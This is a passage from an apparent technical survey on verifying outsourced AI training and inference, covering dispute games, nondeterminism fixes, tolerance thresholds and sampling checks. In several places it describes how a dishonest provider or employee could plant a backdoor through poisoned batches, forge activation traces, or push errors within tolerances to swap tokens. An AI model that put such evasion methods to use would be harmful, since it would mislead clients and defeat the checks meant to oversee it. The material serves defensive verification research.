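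The proof also assumes that a state contains everything the next step needs. This holds for a training run whose saved states are complete, but not for the individual activations inside a neural network, since an activation can depend on values from much earlier. Two provers could agree on one activation and disagree about the inputs to the next. Anchuri and colleagues solve this by pairing each activation with a hash of all the activations before it. If two provers agree on one of these pairs, they also agree on every earlier activation, so the referee can compute the disputed activation from inputs that both accept. The referee takes the weights from a commitment that both provers accepted beforehand. Finding the disputed activation in a trace of a billion would take 30 rounds.

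Finally, each step must have exactly one correct result. Ordinary GPUs don't guarantee this, because they may add the same numbers in different orders and round differently. An honest prover could then lose a dispute. Verde, the best-developed protocol for machine learning, depends on a software library called RepOps that makes different GPUs produce identical results, bit for bit.

### Verde's search for the training step

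Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype for Windows programs, in which each step is very small. A training step is much larger. For a model with 8 billion parameters in 32-bit numbers, the weights take up 32 gigabytes and the optimiser's running averages take up another 64. A referee that ran a whole step would have to download 96 gigabytes and own hardware that can train the model.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by searching twice. Its protocol, developed largely at the machine-learning company Gensyn, first finds the training step where the provers' results diverge, then the single operation within that step where they diverge.

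Binary search works poorly for the first search because it requires the provers to produce any state on request. Storing all 10,000 states would take 960 terabytes. A prover that stored only the middle and final states would have to re-run half the job to answer the second question, a quarter to answer the third, and so on, which adds up to nearly the whole job.

In Verde, the provers save a modest number of checkpoints as they train, and the referee compares all of their hashes at once. With 20 checkpoints, the provers save one every 500 steps. If the first mismatch is at step 3,000, both go back to their checkpoint for step 2,500 and re-run the next 500 steps, this time saving 20 states about 25 steps apart. The third round leaves a gap of one or two steps, and a fourth isolates the step. An honest prover re-runs about 527 steps, at a cost of roughly 4,200 dollars. With 20 checkpoints per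 round, the share of training it re-runs is 1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 and so on, which approaches 1/19, or 5.3 percent.

More checkpoints mean less re-running and more storage. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the trade-off looks like this:

| Checkpoints per round | Rounds | Steps each prover re-runs | Cost of re-running | Storage during the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | nearly 10,000 | about $80,000 | 0.2 TB |
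| 20 | 4 | about 527 | about $4,200 | 1.9 TB |
| 100 | 2 | 100 | $800 | 9.6 TB |
| 10,000 | 1 | none | none | 960 TB |

Arun and colleagues give lower storage figures, a few hundred gigabytes for 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes for 100, but these count only the weights. To resume training from a checkpoint, a prover also needs the optimiser's averages, which triple the checkpoint's size. Hashing is a smaller burden. The researchers took about 15 seconds to hash the full state of an 8-billion-parameter model on an Apple M3 processor. At that rate, hashing 10,000 states would take about 42 hours, and hashing 20 would take five minutes.

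If storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping 100 checkpoints instead of 20 costs about 150 dollars more per month and saves 3,400 dollars in a dispute. For a one-month job, the extra checkpoints pay off if more than about one job in 22 ends in a dispute.

### Verde's search for the operation

A training step consists of many operators, such as matrix multiplications and additions, connected in a graph. Verde puts all of them, including those that work backwards through the model and those that update the weights, in a fixed order. For each operator, the prover records what it does, which operators it is connected to, and the hashes of its input and output tensors (arrays of numbers).

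The checkpoint hash from the first search is the root of a Merkle tree over these records. When the provers send the hashes of their records for the disputed step, the referee recomputes each prover's root and checks that it matches the checkpoint hash that prover gave earlier. A prover therefore can't defend one version of the step in the first search and another in the second.

The referee then finds the first record that differs and asks both provers to open it. The referee can often decide without doing any arithmetic. If the provers disagree about which operator belongs there or how it connects to the others, the referee consults the model that the client specified. If they disagree about an input that came from an earlier operator, the referee checks that operator's record, which both provers accept and which lists the hash of the output. If the input is a weight from the start of the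 step, only the honest prover can show that its version appears in the previous checkpoint.

The referee has to compute something only if the provers agree on the operator and its inputs but not on its output. It then obtains the input tensors, checks their hashes and runs that one operator. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes two orders of magnitude less computation and communication than running the whole step. They did not measure the saving, since their experiments tested the speed of RepOps and not the referee's work. The estimate is plausible because the largest operator in most language models, a matrix multiplication in the attention layer, breaks down into matrix-vector products that each need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

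A weaker referee can narrow the dispute further, as Teutsch and Reitwießner show with matrix multiplication. In the Freivalds example, the prover claimed 23 for an entry in the product that should be 22. The challenger names the entry and lists the running totals of its sum: 0, then 6 after adding 1 × 6, then 22 after adding 2 × 8. The prover must then point to a wrong addition in that list. There is none, so the prover loses. If the challenger had lied instead, one of its totals would have been wrong, and the referee would have needed to check only that total.

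Refereed delegation catches the employee who plants a backdoor as reliably as it catches the company that skips 7,500 steps. If the second prover trains on the client's real dataset, the two runs start to differ at the first poisoned batch. The referee has the dataset, so it can check which prover used the right examples.

### One prover and a challenge period

Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes a deployed version that assigns two providers to each job. For the fine-tuning run, the two would together spend 160,000 dollars on computation and charge 200,000 dollars, even if both are honest. Adding providers makes it more likely that at least one is honest, but each adds the price of another full run.

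The alternative is to hire one prover and let anyone object. The prover posts its result, which stands unless someone challenges it within a set period. Teutsch and Reitwießner designed their version, the verification game, for the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum's network of computers acts as the referee, because it runs small programs reliably but can't run large ones. Optimistic rollups, services that process transactions outside the main blockchain and post the results to it, work much the same way.

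In each round of the verification game, the prover posts the Merkle roots of a fixed number of evenly spaced states, and the challenger replies with the index of the first root that differs from its own. The referee checks only that the prover posted the right number of roots and that the challenger's reply is in range. The next round covers the interval just before the disputed state. With 20 roots per round, as in Verde, a run of 10,000 steps takes four rounds. When one step remains, the prover opens the parts of the states before and after it that the step uses, and the referee runs the step. A prover that posts an invalid opening loses immediately.

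Unlike a prover in Verde, the challenger never commits to a trace of its own and only has to show that the posted result is wrong. Every step in an honest prover's trace is valid, so a false challenge ends at a valid step and fails. If the result is false, an honest challenger keeps choosing an interval that begins with a correct state and ends with an incorrect one, so the single step that remains must be invalid. A cheating prover forfeits its deposit, and a challenger who raised a false alarm pays the cost of the game.

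*SAKSHI* (Bhat, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes the same arrangement for answers from AI models. A model's layers don't always form a single chain, so the referee searches a graph instead. If the provers agree about a layer's output, the referee can rule out that layer and every layer that feeds into it. If they disagree, the referee can rule out every other layer that doesn't feed into it. The referee asks about whichever layer splits the graph most evenly. According to the paper, the search takes fewer than ten rounds for a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

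With a challenge period, the client pays for one run instead of two, but a challenger can't tell whether a result is false without re-running the job, at least as far as the first error. An honest job has no error, so checking it means re-running all of it, at the full 80,000 dollars. If someone checks every job, the total computation is the same as with two provers, and the challenger pays for the second run instead of the client. If nobody checks, the prover can post any result. Teutsch and Reitwießner consider it unrealistic to rely on volunteers, and they propose planting deliberate errors and paying a prize to whoever finds one.

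### Deadlines, missing data and false alarms

The challenge period has to be longer than a re-run takes. Suppose the whole job takes just under seven days, at one minute per training step. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) reports that the major optimistic rollups allow about seven days for challenges. A challenger who began as soon as the result appeared would finish with just over an hour to spare, and one who began on the second day would be too late.

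A longer period would help, but the client would have to wait longer before relying on the model. The prover could instead publish its 20 checkpoints, and 20 machines could each re-run one segment in a little over eight hours. If every re-run segment ends at the next published checkpoint, the whole run is correct. The check takes the same total computation, and each machine has to download 96 gigabytes.

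A prover that is about to lose may stop answering, so the verification game has deadlines, and anyone who misses one loses immediately. The deadlines must give an honest prover enough time to do its work. In the second round of Verde with 20 checkpoints, the prover has to re-run 500 steps. If each step takes a minute, this takes more than eight hours, so an honest prover would lose under a one-hour limit.

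Deadlines also create a way to cheat, because an attacker who can block the other side's messages wins by default. On a blockchain, the attacker would need enough control over the network to decide which transactions it accepts. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, rollups chose seven-day deadlines largely because of this threat. Teutsch and Reitwießner assume that nobody can censor individual messages, because Ethereum's operators can't easily tell what a transaction does without running it. A client that acts as its own referee avoids this problem, though a prover's internet connection can still fail.

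Missing data can prevent a challenge. To re-run a job, a challenger needs the starting weights, the dataset and the random seed. The client can supply these for a fine-tuning run, if it is willing to show its data to strangers. But if a provider answers questions with a secret model, outsiders don't have the weights they need to re-run the job. Publishing a hash of the weights doesn't help, because a challenger can't run the model from a hash.

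A referee can't easily punish a prover for withholding data. If a challenger complains that a file never arrived, the prover can claim that it sent the file, and running one step of the computation won't show who is lying. The usual solution is to require the prover to publish its data through a separate service that keeps it available for download. Bhat and colleagues use such a service in settling disputes, but in their design the prover may wait to commit its output there until a dispute requires it. A dishonest prover could then refuse to commit it, unless the rules treat a missing output as a loss.

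Groundless challenges can hurt an honest prover even if it wins every one. Each dispute costs it about 4,200 dollars in re-running, so five challenges aimed at different parts of the run would cost more than its 20,000-dollar profit. The challenger's deposit must cover this cost as well as the referee's. Deposits do not prevent delay, though, because an attacker with enough money can open many accounts and challenge from each. At nearly nine hours per dispute, a prover that fought 1,000 challengers one at a time would need about a year.

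*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) describes a way to get through many disputes faster. The honest party fights one dispute, then about two at once, then four, and uses what it wins in each round to fund its deposits for the next. It can deal with 1,000 challengers in ten rounds, and the deposit it must fund itself doesn't grow with their number. For a training job, it would also need enough hardware to re-run many segments at the same time. The roles can also be reversed, with many malicious provers posting more false results than an honest challenger can afford to dispute.

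### When nobody disagrees

If all the provers return the same false answer, no game takes place. Suppose both companies stop after 2,500 steps and return identical models. The referee sees two matching hashes and accepts the result at once, and the companies save 120,000 dollars between them. In the version with a challenge period, a false result also passes if everyone who re-runs the job keeps quiet. As *Looking for Attention* (2025) notes, the arrangement depends on at least one honest validator who is paying attention and ready to start a dispute.

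The referee can also accept a false result when both provers are dishonest. Suppose one company stops at step 2,500, while an employee at the other poisons the batch at step 9,000. The runs first differ at step 2,501, where the second company's work is correct, so it wins the dispute and the client receives the model with the backdoor. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that if every prover is dishonest, Verde exposes all but one of them, and the referee accepts the remaining prover's false result.

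*Specular* (2022) includes the missing condition in its summary of refereed delegation: the two servers must not collude. Provers can also fail together without colluding, for example if both rent machines in the same data centre and an intruder there alters both runs in the same way. A client that hires two companies therefore needs to know who owns them and whose hardware they use, and the trace contains neither fact.

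## Making honest runs of the same model agree

Dispute games need honest provers to agree exactly, which ordinary GPUs don't guarantee. Two honest companies that start from the same weights, data and random seed will often finish with different models, because GPUs can add the same numbers in different orders, and the order affects the rounding.

Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it computes 100.4, rounds this to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

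Floating-point numbers behave the same way with more digits. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) add 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in two different orders. The 32-bit totals differ very slightly, but the exact total lies almost midway between two neighbouring 16-bit numbers, so rounding to 16 bits gives 23.391 for one order and 23.375 for the other.

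A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads and then combines the partial sums, and different types of GPU split it differently. The order of the additions can vary even on a single GPU. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, who found that hosted language models give varying answers mainly because the server's load changes. The load affects how many requests the server processes in each batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites tests of a 7-billion-parameter model in which changing the batch size, GPU count and GPU generation shifted accuracy by up to nine percentage points.

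In a dispute, these differences can hide a real fraud. Suppose an honest company trains on H100s, while a rival trains on older A100s and stops after 2,500 of the 10,000 steps. Because of rounding, the two runs already differ after step 1, so the search ends there. The referee, also using an A100, reproduces the rival's result. The honest company loses, and nobody looks at the 7,500 missing steps. A verifier that re-runs the job by itself also can't tell whether a mismatch comes from fraud or just a different GPU.

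Small differences between honest runs grow during training, so ignoring them doesn't solve the problem. Each step starts from weights that already differ and adds new rounding differences. Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier and fine-tuned GPT-2 on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using the same software, seed and deterministic settings. Runs on the same type of GPU matched exactly, but between types the weights kept drifting apart. A tolerance wide enough to accept the final weights of an honest run could also accept those of a dishonest one.

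### Fixing the order of operations

RepOps, the library that Verde depends on, makes every GPU add in the same order. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum, so a GPU can compute different entries in parallel without affecting the result. Within each entry, RepOps adds the products one after another, so every GPU rounds at the same points.

This leaves some of the GPU's parallel hardware idle. Arun and colleagues put the slowdown on large matrices at under 30 percent in their introduction, 30 to 60 percent in a later section, and, in their benchmarks, about 35 percent on one GPU and 60 to 70 percent on another. Their tests of whole models are a better guide. On an A100, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 58 percent longer to run and 67 percent longer to train. On the smaller T4, the same model took 218 percent longer to run and 374 percent longer to train. On a larger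 A100, an 8-billion-parameter Llama took 98 percent longer to run and 126 percent longer to fine-tune, although the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

All of these tests compare RepOps with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Developers commonly train in 16-bit formats, which are faster, so the slowdown relative to normal practice is probably larger than the tests show. Arun and colleagues chose 32 bits because more GPUs follow the floating-point standard, IEEE 754, at that precision.

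The original RepOps also handled only one GPU per run. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, extend it to a language model with 1.61 billion parameters trained on many GPUs. Anyone can replay a single step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and should get the same bits. To achieve this, the team had to fix much more than the order of sums:

- Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. RepOps always uses two.
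- Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so RepOps makes every other device do the same.
- Different devices produce different random numbers from the same seed. RepOps computes each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence.
- The order of the training data normally depends on how many GPUs share the work. OPEN-1B uses one fixed sequence, whatever the number of GPUs.

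The GPUs must also combine their results in a fixed order, so that one machine can repeat the same additions in sequence. Replaying the whole run on one machine would still take too long, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many auditors each check a few steps.

Numbers can be added in parallel and still in a fixed order. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes ReproFuse, which cuts each sum into segments, adds the segments in parallel, and then combines their totals in a fixed order. The number of segments depends only on the length of the sum, not on the batch size or the type of GPU. The method still relies on every GPU performing 32-bit arithmetic correctly. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* cites a loss of about 20 percent of matrix-multiplication speed for another set of fixed-order programs, which make a request's answer independent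 of the rest of its batch.

### Recording the doubtful roundings

Srivastava and colleagues let each GPU add numbers in its own order and remove the resulting differences afterwards. The prover and the auditor (the verifier that repeats the training) both compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after each layer. The researchers hope that the differences affect only the extra digits, which the rounding discards.

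This usually works, but it fails when a value lies close to the midpoint between two rounded numbers. Suppose both parties round to one decimal place. If the prover gets 2.4501 and the auditor 2.4499, the prover rounds to 2.5 and the auditor to 2.4. The prover therefore records that it rounded up, and the auditor rounds up too.

The prover must record a rounding direction only for values close to a midpoint, and write "ignore" for the rest. Otherwise, a prover that gets 2.5001 would round to 2.5 and record "down", and an auditor that gets 2.4999 and follows that direction would end up with 2.4.

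The method produced identical models on all three types of GPU. In a prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the prover and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The size of the records is a bigger problem than the extra time. For GPT-2, which has only 117 million parameters, each step of 512 tokens produced about 20 megabytes of records, even after compression. At 100,000 tokens per step, a run of 10,000 steps would produce about 39 terabytes.

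Nearly all of that data is unnecessary, since the auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step. Coarser rounding eliminated the corrections in these tests with little effect on the models' quality, but it slowed training. Arun and colleagues object that the differences aren't guaranteed to stay within the extra digits.

The records also give a cheating prover some influence over the result. If it knows which GPU the auditor will use, it can find the values that fall close to a rounding midpoint and choose which way each one rounds. With n such values, it can choose among 2^n models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that it can't plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, because every one of those models comes from the correct data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work. The argument holds only if the auditor checks that its own value is also close to the midpoint before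 it follows a record. Otherwise the prover could dictate how any value rounds.

### Fixing the hardware and software

Another option is to make everyone use the same hardware and software. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes an inference service whose requests specify the GPU type, driver version, software package and random seed. The service also uses its own matrix routines, which combine partial sums in a fixed pattern.

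The team compared 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, and every result matched bit for bit. Results also matched when the team varied the batch size by 20 percent or ran other jobs on the same GPUs. Generating answers took 1.8 percent longer than with NVIDIA's standard routines. These measurements come from the team's own company and cover only inference.

No results matched between an A100 and an H100. The model's raw scores differed by only about one part in ten million, but a check for equal bytes fails on any difference. A verifier therefore needs the same type of GPU as the prover, and somebody has to keep that type available for as long as disputes can arise. The system still uses some closed-source NVIDIA routines, so outsiders can test whether these always give the same result but can't inspect the code. Faulty memory can also break the match. Alves and colleagues ran into this during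 testing and now require error-correcting memory.

### Accepting results within a tolerance

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) allows honest results to differ within set limits. The model's owner publishes commitments to the weights and operator graph, along with error limits for each operator. A challenger re-runs the model and opens a dispute if the prover's result differs by more than the limits allow. The two sides then narrow the dispute to one operator, as in Verde, but the challenger looks for the first part of the graph whose output is outside the limits.

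TAO has two kinds of limit. One comes from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, a single operation has a relative error of at most u = 2^-24, or about 0.00000006. If a machine adds n numbers in sequence, the errors can accumulate to at most:

|computed sum - exact sum| ≤ γ · (|x1| + ... + |xn|), where γ = (n-1)u / (1 - (n-1)u)

For 4,096 numbers of size about 1, this bound allows an error of about 1. If half of the numbers are negative, the total may be only around 64. The bound is loose because it assumes that every rounding goes in the same direction. If rounding errors are independent and average to zero, a tighter bound that grows with the square root of n holds with a probability of at least 99.93 percent. In this example, it allows an error of 0.06.

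Yao and colleagues set the other kind of limit by measurement. They ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU, and compared the output of every operator between each pair of GPUs. For each operator, they calculated many percentiles of the differences, from the 1st up to the maximum, and set the threshold for each percentile at three times the largest value seen, to leave a safety margin. The differences in a prover's output have to stay below the threshold at every percentile, so the output can't contain a few large errors or many moderate ones. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

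Once a dispute has been narrowed to one operator, the referee can check the result against the theoretical bound without trusting anyone else. If the result is inside that bound, a committee re-runs the operator and votes on whether the result meets the stricter measured thresholds, so this second check depends on a majority of the committee being honest.

TAO added 0.3 percent to the response time of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, by turning on deterministic settings when the model was already running in 32-bit arithmetic. A provider that normally serves the model in 16 bits would also have to double the memory for its weights. In a dispute, the challenger has to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times the work of running the model once.

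### What a cheating prover can do within the tolerance

A tolerance lets a prover choose among many acceptable results. Yao and colleagues tested whether it could use this freedom to change a model's prediction. Their simulated attacker knew the model, the input and all the limits. It added a small error to the output of each operator, using the model's gradients to find errors that pushed the prediction towards a chosen target while staying within the limits. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, with a range where the rate depended on how far the target was from the model's original prediction.

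| Model | Measured thresholds | Probabilistic bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text classifier) | 0% | 0% | 14.6 to 58.6% |
| ResNet-152 (image classifier) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B (language model) | 0% | 0.6 to 2.4% | 6.4 to 12.6% |

The attack also failed against measured thresholds three times as loose, and none of 1,000 honest runs triggered a dispute. Yao and colleagues report that attacks on the theoretical bounds succeeded up to 2.4 percent of the time, but this figure is for the probabilistic version. Far more attacks succeeded against the true worst-case bound, which is the only one that can never reject an honest result.

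The zeros are less reassuring than they look because the targets were very hard to reach. Yao and colleagues ranked all possible outputs by how far their scores fell below the model's top choice, split them into five groups and picked one target at random from each. In the easiest group, the attack on Qwen3-8B closed the gap by an average of 0.77 points, or 4.2 percent. That implies a typical gap of about 18 points, which makes the target tens of millions of times less likely than the model's top choice.

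A cheating provider could pick an easier target by changing a token that the model chose by a small margin. A gap of 0.77 points means the top token is only about twice as likely as the next one, and language models often face choices that close. The results therefore suggest that a provider could sometimes swap the top token for the runner-up without exceeding the measured thresholds. This matters if the model is asked a yes-or-no question and money depends on the answer. It also affects longer answers, since every later token depends on the changed one.

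Yao and colleagues suggest committing in advance to a rule for choosing between near ties. This would take the choice away from the provider in most cases. But honest runs could still differ on whether a gap is small enough to count as a near tie.

The experiments also covered only a single pass through each model, not long answers or training. The failure of one search method does not show that no successful attack exists. Yao and colleagues argue that a targeted attack would cost a provider far more than its fee, but the expense would not deter an employee who wants to plant a backdoor.

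Conversely, rounding on new hardware or software may fall outside the published thresholds, so honest provers could face disputes until someone repeats the measurements.

### Choosing between exact and tolerant agreement

For inference, the choice between a tolerance and an exact match depends on what the client fears. According to Yao and colleagues, a provider that substitutes a smaller model or secretly rounds the weights will usually produce errors far outside even the theoretical bounds. A tolerance is enough to catch this, and it lets providers use whatever GPUs they have. If a single token could decide a payment, the client should insist on an exact match. EigenAI's results suggest that this adds little overhead when the prover and verifier can use the same type of GPU.

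Training needs exact agreement more often, because a prover can push a weight in the same direction at every step. Jin and colleagues check training by re-running each block from the prover's own recorded state and allowing for rounding differences. Suppose a verifier uses a similar check and allows a weight to be off by one millionth after each step. Over 10,000 steps, honest errors in random directions would add up to about 100 millionths. A prover that always pushed the same way could move the weight by 10,000 millionths, and every step would pass. Training may then amplify the change. Nobody has shown that this is enough to plant a backdoor, but the published attack experiments don't rule it out.

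The remedies would add very different amounts to the 80,000-dollar fine-tuning run, assuming that cost rises in proportion to running time:

| Method | Measured slowdown | Extra cost per run | Who can check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepOps | 67 to 126% (training, A100) | $53,600 to $100,800 | anyone with a supported device | Arun and colleagues |
| Recorded roundings | 20 to 40% (training) | $16,000 to $32,000, plus storage | anyone who receives the records | Srivastava and colleagues |
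| Fixed hardware and software | 1.8% (inference) | $1,440 if training is similar | anyone with the same type of GPU | Alves and colleagues |
| Tolerance | 0.3% (inference) | $240 if training is similar | anyone with a GPU covered by the thresholds | Yao and colleagues |

Both provers have to accept the slowdown on every job, because they can't know in advance which jobs will be disputed. An honest prover loses money if the slowdown exceeds 25 percent.

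A client that hires two companies can get exact agreement most cheaply by requiring both to use the same type of GPU and the same software. The evidence that this works for training is limited but encouraging. Srivastava and colleagues got identical models from repeated runs on one type of GPU. A job that needs many GPUs would also have to fix how they combine their results, as OPEN-1B does. But the requirement leaves fewer companies to choose from and makes it more likely that both rent their machines from the same data centre. RepOps costs much more, but it lets the client pick a second prover that uses different hardware and rents from a different data centre.

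## Re-checking a random sample of the work

A client that can get honest runs to agree can re-run a few randomly chosen pieces of the job and compare them with the prover's record, instead of hiring a second company to repeat the whole job. Re-running five steps of the fine-tuning job costs 40 dollars and almost always catches a prover who skipped three quarters of the job's steps.

Once the prover has committed to the state after every step, the verifier picks some steps at random. For each one, the prover opens the states before and after the step. The verifier then runs the step from the first state and compares the result with the second. The verifier also checks that the trace starts from the agreed base model and ends with the delivered one, because otherwise the prover could commit to a genuine trace of a different job.

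### The chance of missing a false step

If m of the N steps in the trace are false, one random draw misses them all with probability 1 - m/N. The chance that k draws all miss is about:

(1 - m/N)^k

The exact chance is slightly lower if the verifier never draws the same step twice.

If a prover skips 7,500 of the 10,000 steps, each random draw has a 1/4 chance of missing the false ones, so five draws all miss about once in 1,000 times. The prover can't avoid this by rearranging the trace, because to make a state follow correctly from the one before it, it has to run the step it was trying to skip.

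The employee who plants a backdoor leaves much less to find. Suppose the employee poisons one batch and then lets training continue as normal. Every later state differs from that of a clean run, but each follows correctly from the state before it, so the trace contains only one false step. A sample of 100 steps includes that step 1 percent of the time. In general, the chance of finding a single false step equals the share of the job that the verifier re-runs.

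The table gives the number of draws, without repeats, needed for a 99.9 percent chance of catching the prover:

| False steps | Cost avoided by skipping them | Draws needed | Cost of re-running them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | $60,000 | 5 | $40 |
| 1,000 | $8,000 | 66 | $528 |
| 100 | $800 | 665 | $5,320 |
| 1 | $8 | 9,990 | $79,920 |

A client worried only about a lazy prover can use a small sample, near the top of the table. Skipping 100 steps saves the prover just 800 dollars, so a penalty can deter it even if detection is unlikely. The chance of catching a backdoor depends largely on how many batches the employee has to poison. If it takes 100, re-checking 100 random steps catches at least one of them about 63 percent of the time.

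These costs assume that the prover can open any state, which would require 960 terabytes of storage for the 8-billion-parameter model. If the prover keeps only 20 checkpoints, the verifier has to re-run 500 steps at a time. A prover that skips 7,500 steps can confine them to 15 of the 20 segments, and the verifier must then re-run four segments to reduce its chance of missing them to about one in 1,000. This costs 16,000 dollars, compared with 40 dollars when the prover can open any state.

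Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)*, also distinguish lazy provers from adversarial ones. In their example, the job is to add up a list of prime numbers. The prover enters each prime in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether a value has been entered, with a small rate of false positives. The verifier recomputes a random sample of the primes and looks them up. This catches a prover that made up some primes to save work. But a prover that finds every prime and then reports a false total will pass, because the verifier never checks the addition. To catch that, Dallachiesa and colleagues re-run a random fraction of whole jobs, so the chance of catching a false total equals the chance that its job is picked.

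A Bloom filter takes less space than a Merkle tree but is a poor fit for training. The verifier can't use it to find the state before a given step, so without saved checkpoints the verifier has to re-run the job from the beginning to reach that state.

### Following a path through the network

A verifier can also use sampling to check a single answer from a neural network. A simple test would pick one activation at random, recompute it from the activations that feed into it, and compare the two values. Anchuri and colleagues rejected this test because in their experiments a wrong model's activations differed noticeably only in the later layers. Early layers pick out simple features, which similar models compute in much the same way, so a random check there will probably pass.

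The path test starts at a randomly chosen output. The verifier recomputes it from all the activations that feed into it, using the correct model's weights. The verifier then picks one of those activations at random, recomputes it from the layer below, and continues this way down to the input, which the client knows because it sent the question. Every path therefore includes the later layers and connects the output to the real input through an unbroken chain of checks.

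The researchers first tried this on two copies of ResNet-18, a small image classifier. They trained one to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels, then ran both on 3,522 pictures of dogs. They followed 50 random paths for each picture, and the average gap between the two models' values along a path was never below 0.070. They then compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, whose weights differ by about 5 percent. The average gap grew from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

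Anchuri and colleagues measured these gaps by running both models' activations through the correct model's weights and comparing the results. A real verifier doesn't have the correct model's activations, so it can only check whether each claimed activation fits the claimed activations below it. The experiments make it likely that a wrong model would fail the test, but they don't directly give the test's error rate. The researchers also leave to future work the security of low-precision models, where a cheating provider could exploit the rounding.

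A more determined provider could take its answer from a cheap model and forge a trace that fits the correct weights. The researchers tried to forge such traces with gradient descent, which improves a guess through many small corrections. Across about 3.5 million paths tested for Llama-2-7B, the smallest gap between the forged and true activations was 0.373. In another attack, they took the correct model's output, swapped the scores of the most and least likely tokens, and adjusted the activations to match, which left gaps of at least 0.031. They also tried and failed to work backwards from the output of a small network.

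These failures do not rule out better forgeries, and one simple forgery would usually work. A provider can run the correct model, change one activation in one layer, and compute everything after it honestly. Only the changed activation fails the check, so the verifier has one false entry to find, as with the single poisoned batch. A path passes through that activation with probability 1/N, where N is the number of activations in the layer. For a layer with 4,096 activations, as in Llama-2-7B, the verifier would need about 12,000 paths for a 95 percent chance of catching the change. The provider saves no money, since it has run the right model, but it may be able to change the answer.

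This is why Anchuri and colleagues claim only to detect a different model, not every false trace. But their test adds very little work. On one desktop machine, committing to a Llama-2-7B trace took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a path took 12.4 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. The opened path is 3.4 megabytes and reveals some of the weights, which a provider that keeps its model secret may not accept.

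### Checking generated text in one pass

A verifier that has the model can re-run a whole answer in less GPU time than it took to generate by feeding the finished text through the model in a single pass, as zkAgent does to prove an answer. This takes about the same amount of arithmetic, but the GPU doesn't have to read the weights from memory again for every token.

Estimates of the saving vary widely. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, estimate that checking text is three to five times faster than generating it. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a reasoning model trained partly on untrusted machines, reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, claim that checking takes about 1 percent as much computation as generating.

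The 1 percent figure is hard to accept as a general estimate. Wang and colleagues divide the length of the question by the combined length of the question and answer, which gives 1 percent only if the answer is 99 times as long as the question. Their formula also leaves out the verifier's work in processing the answer. A 100-fold speed-up is easier to believe for a single request on an otherwise idle GPU. A busy provider already reads the weights once for many requests, so it gains less from processing an answer in a single pass.

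The client can reduce the computation further by checking only some answers. In *INTELLECT-2*, the provider does not know which batches the validators will check, and it loses money if a checked batch fails. In VeriLLM, the provider commits to the model's internal states with a Merkle root before a random function selects the values to compare.

All of these methods have to allow for rounding, since the single pass adds numbers in a different order. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) does this by comparing only the largest activations, which rounding affects least. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer and their positions. It stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial that gives the right value at each position, which takes 258 bytes instead of the 768 needed for a plain list of positions and values.

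The verifier finds the 128 largest values in its own pass and looks up each position in the polynomial. With 16-bit arithmetic, it rejects the record if more than 38 of the values have the wrong order of magnitude, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average. Ong and colleagues report that in tests on three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

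Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds miss smaller changes, such as some forms of rounding. But when they trained a separate classifier for each model on the same measurements, it detected weights rounded to 4 bits from only a few tokens.

A harder problem is that activations don't show how the provider chose the text. A provider could write the answer with a small model, run the finished text through the correct model, and submit genuine activations. This could take less compute than honest work, because the provider can run the correct model over the finished text in a single pass, as the verifier does. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that this pass takes 20 to 33 percent as much compute as generating the text, though they argue that cheating this way takes as much compute as honest work because the provider still has to run the correct model.

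Their main method addresses this problem by checking the choice of tokens. A language model gives every possible token a score. The provider usually adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the client and provider agree on the random seed in advance, the verifier can reproduce the noise and predict the token. Suppose "cat" scores 5.0 and "dog" scores 4.6, and the noise adds 0.1 to "cat" and 0.7 to "dog". The totals are 5.1 and 5.3, so an honest provider should return "dog". If it returns "cat", the verifier records a gap of 0.2.

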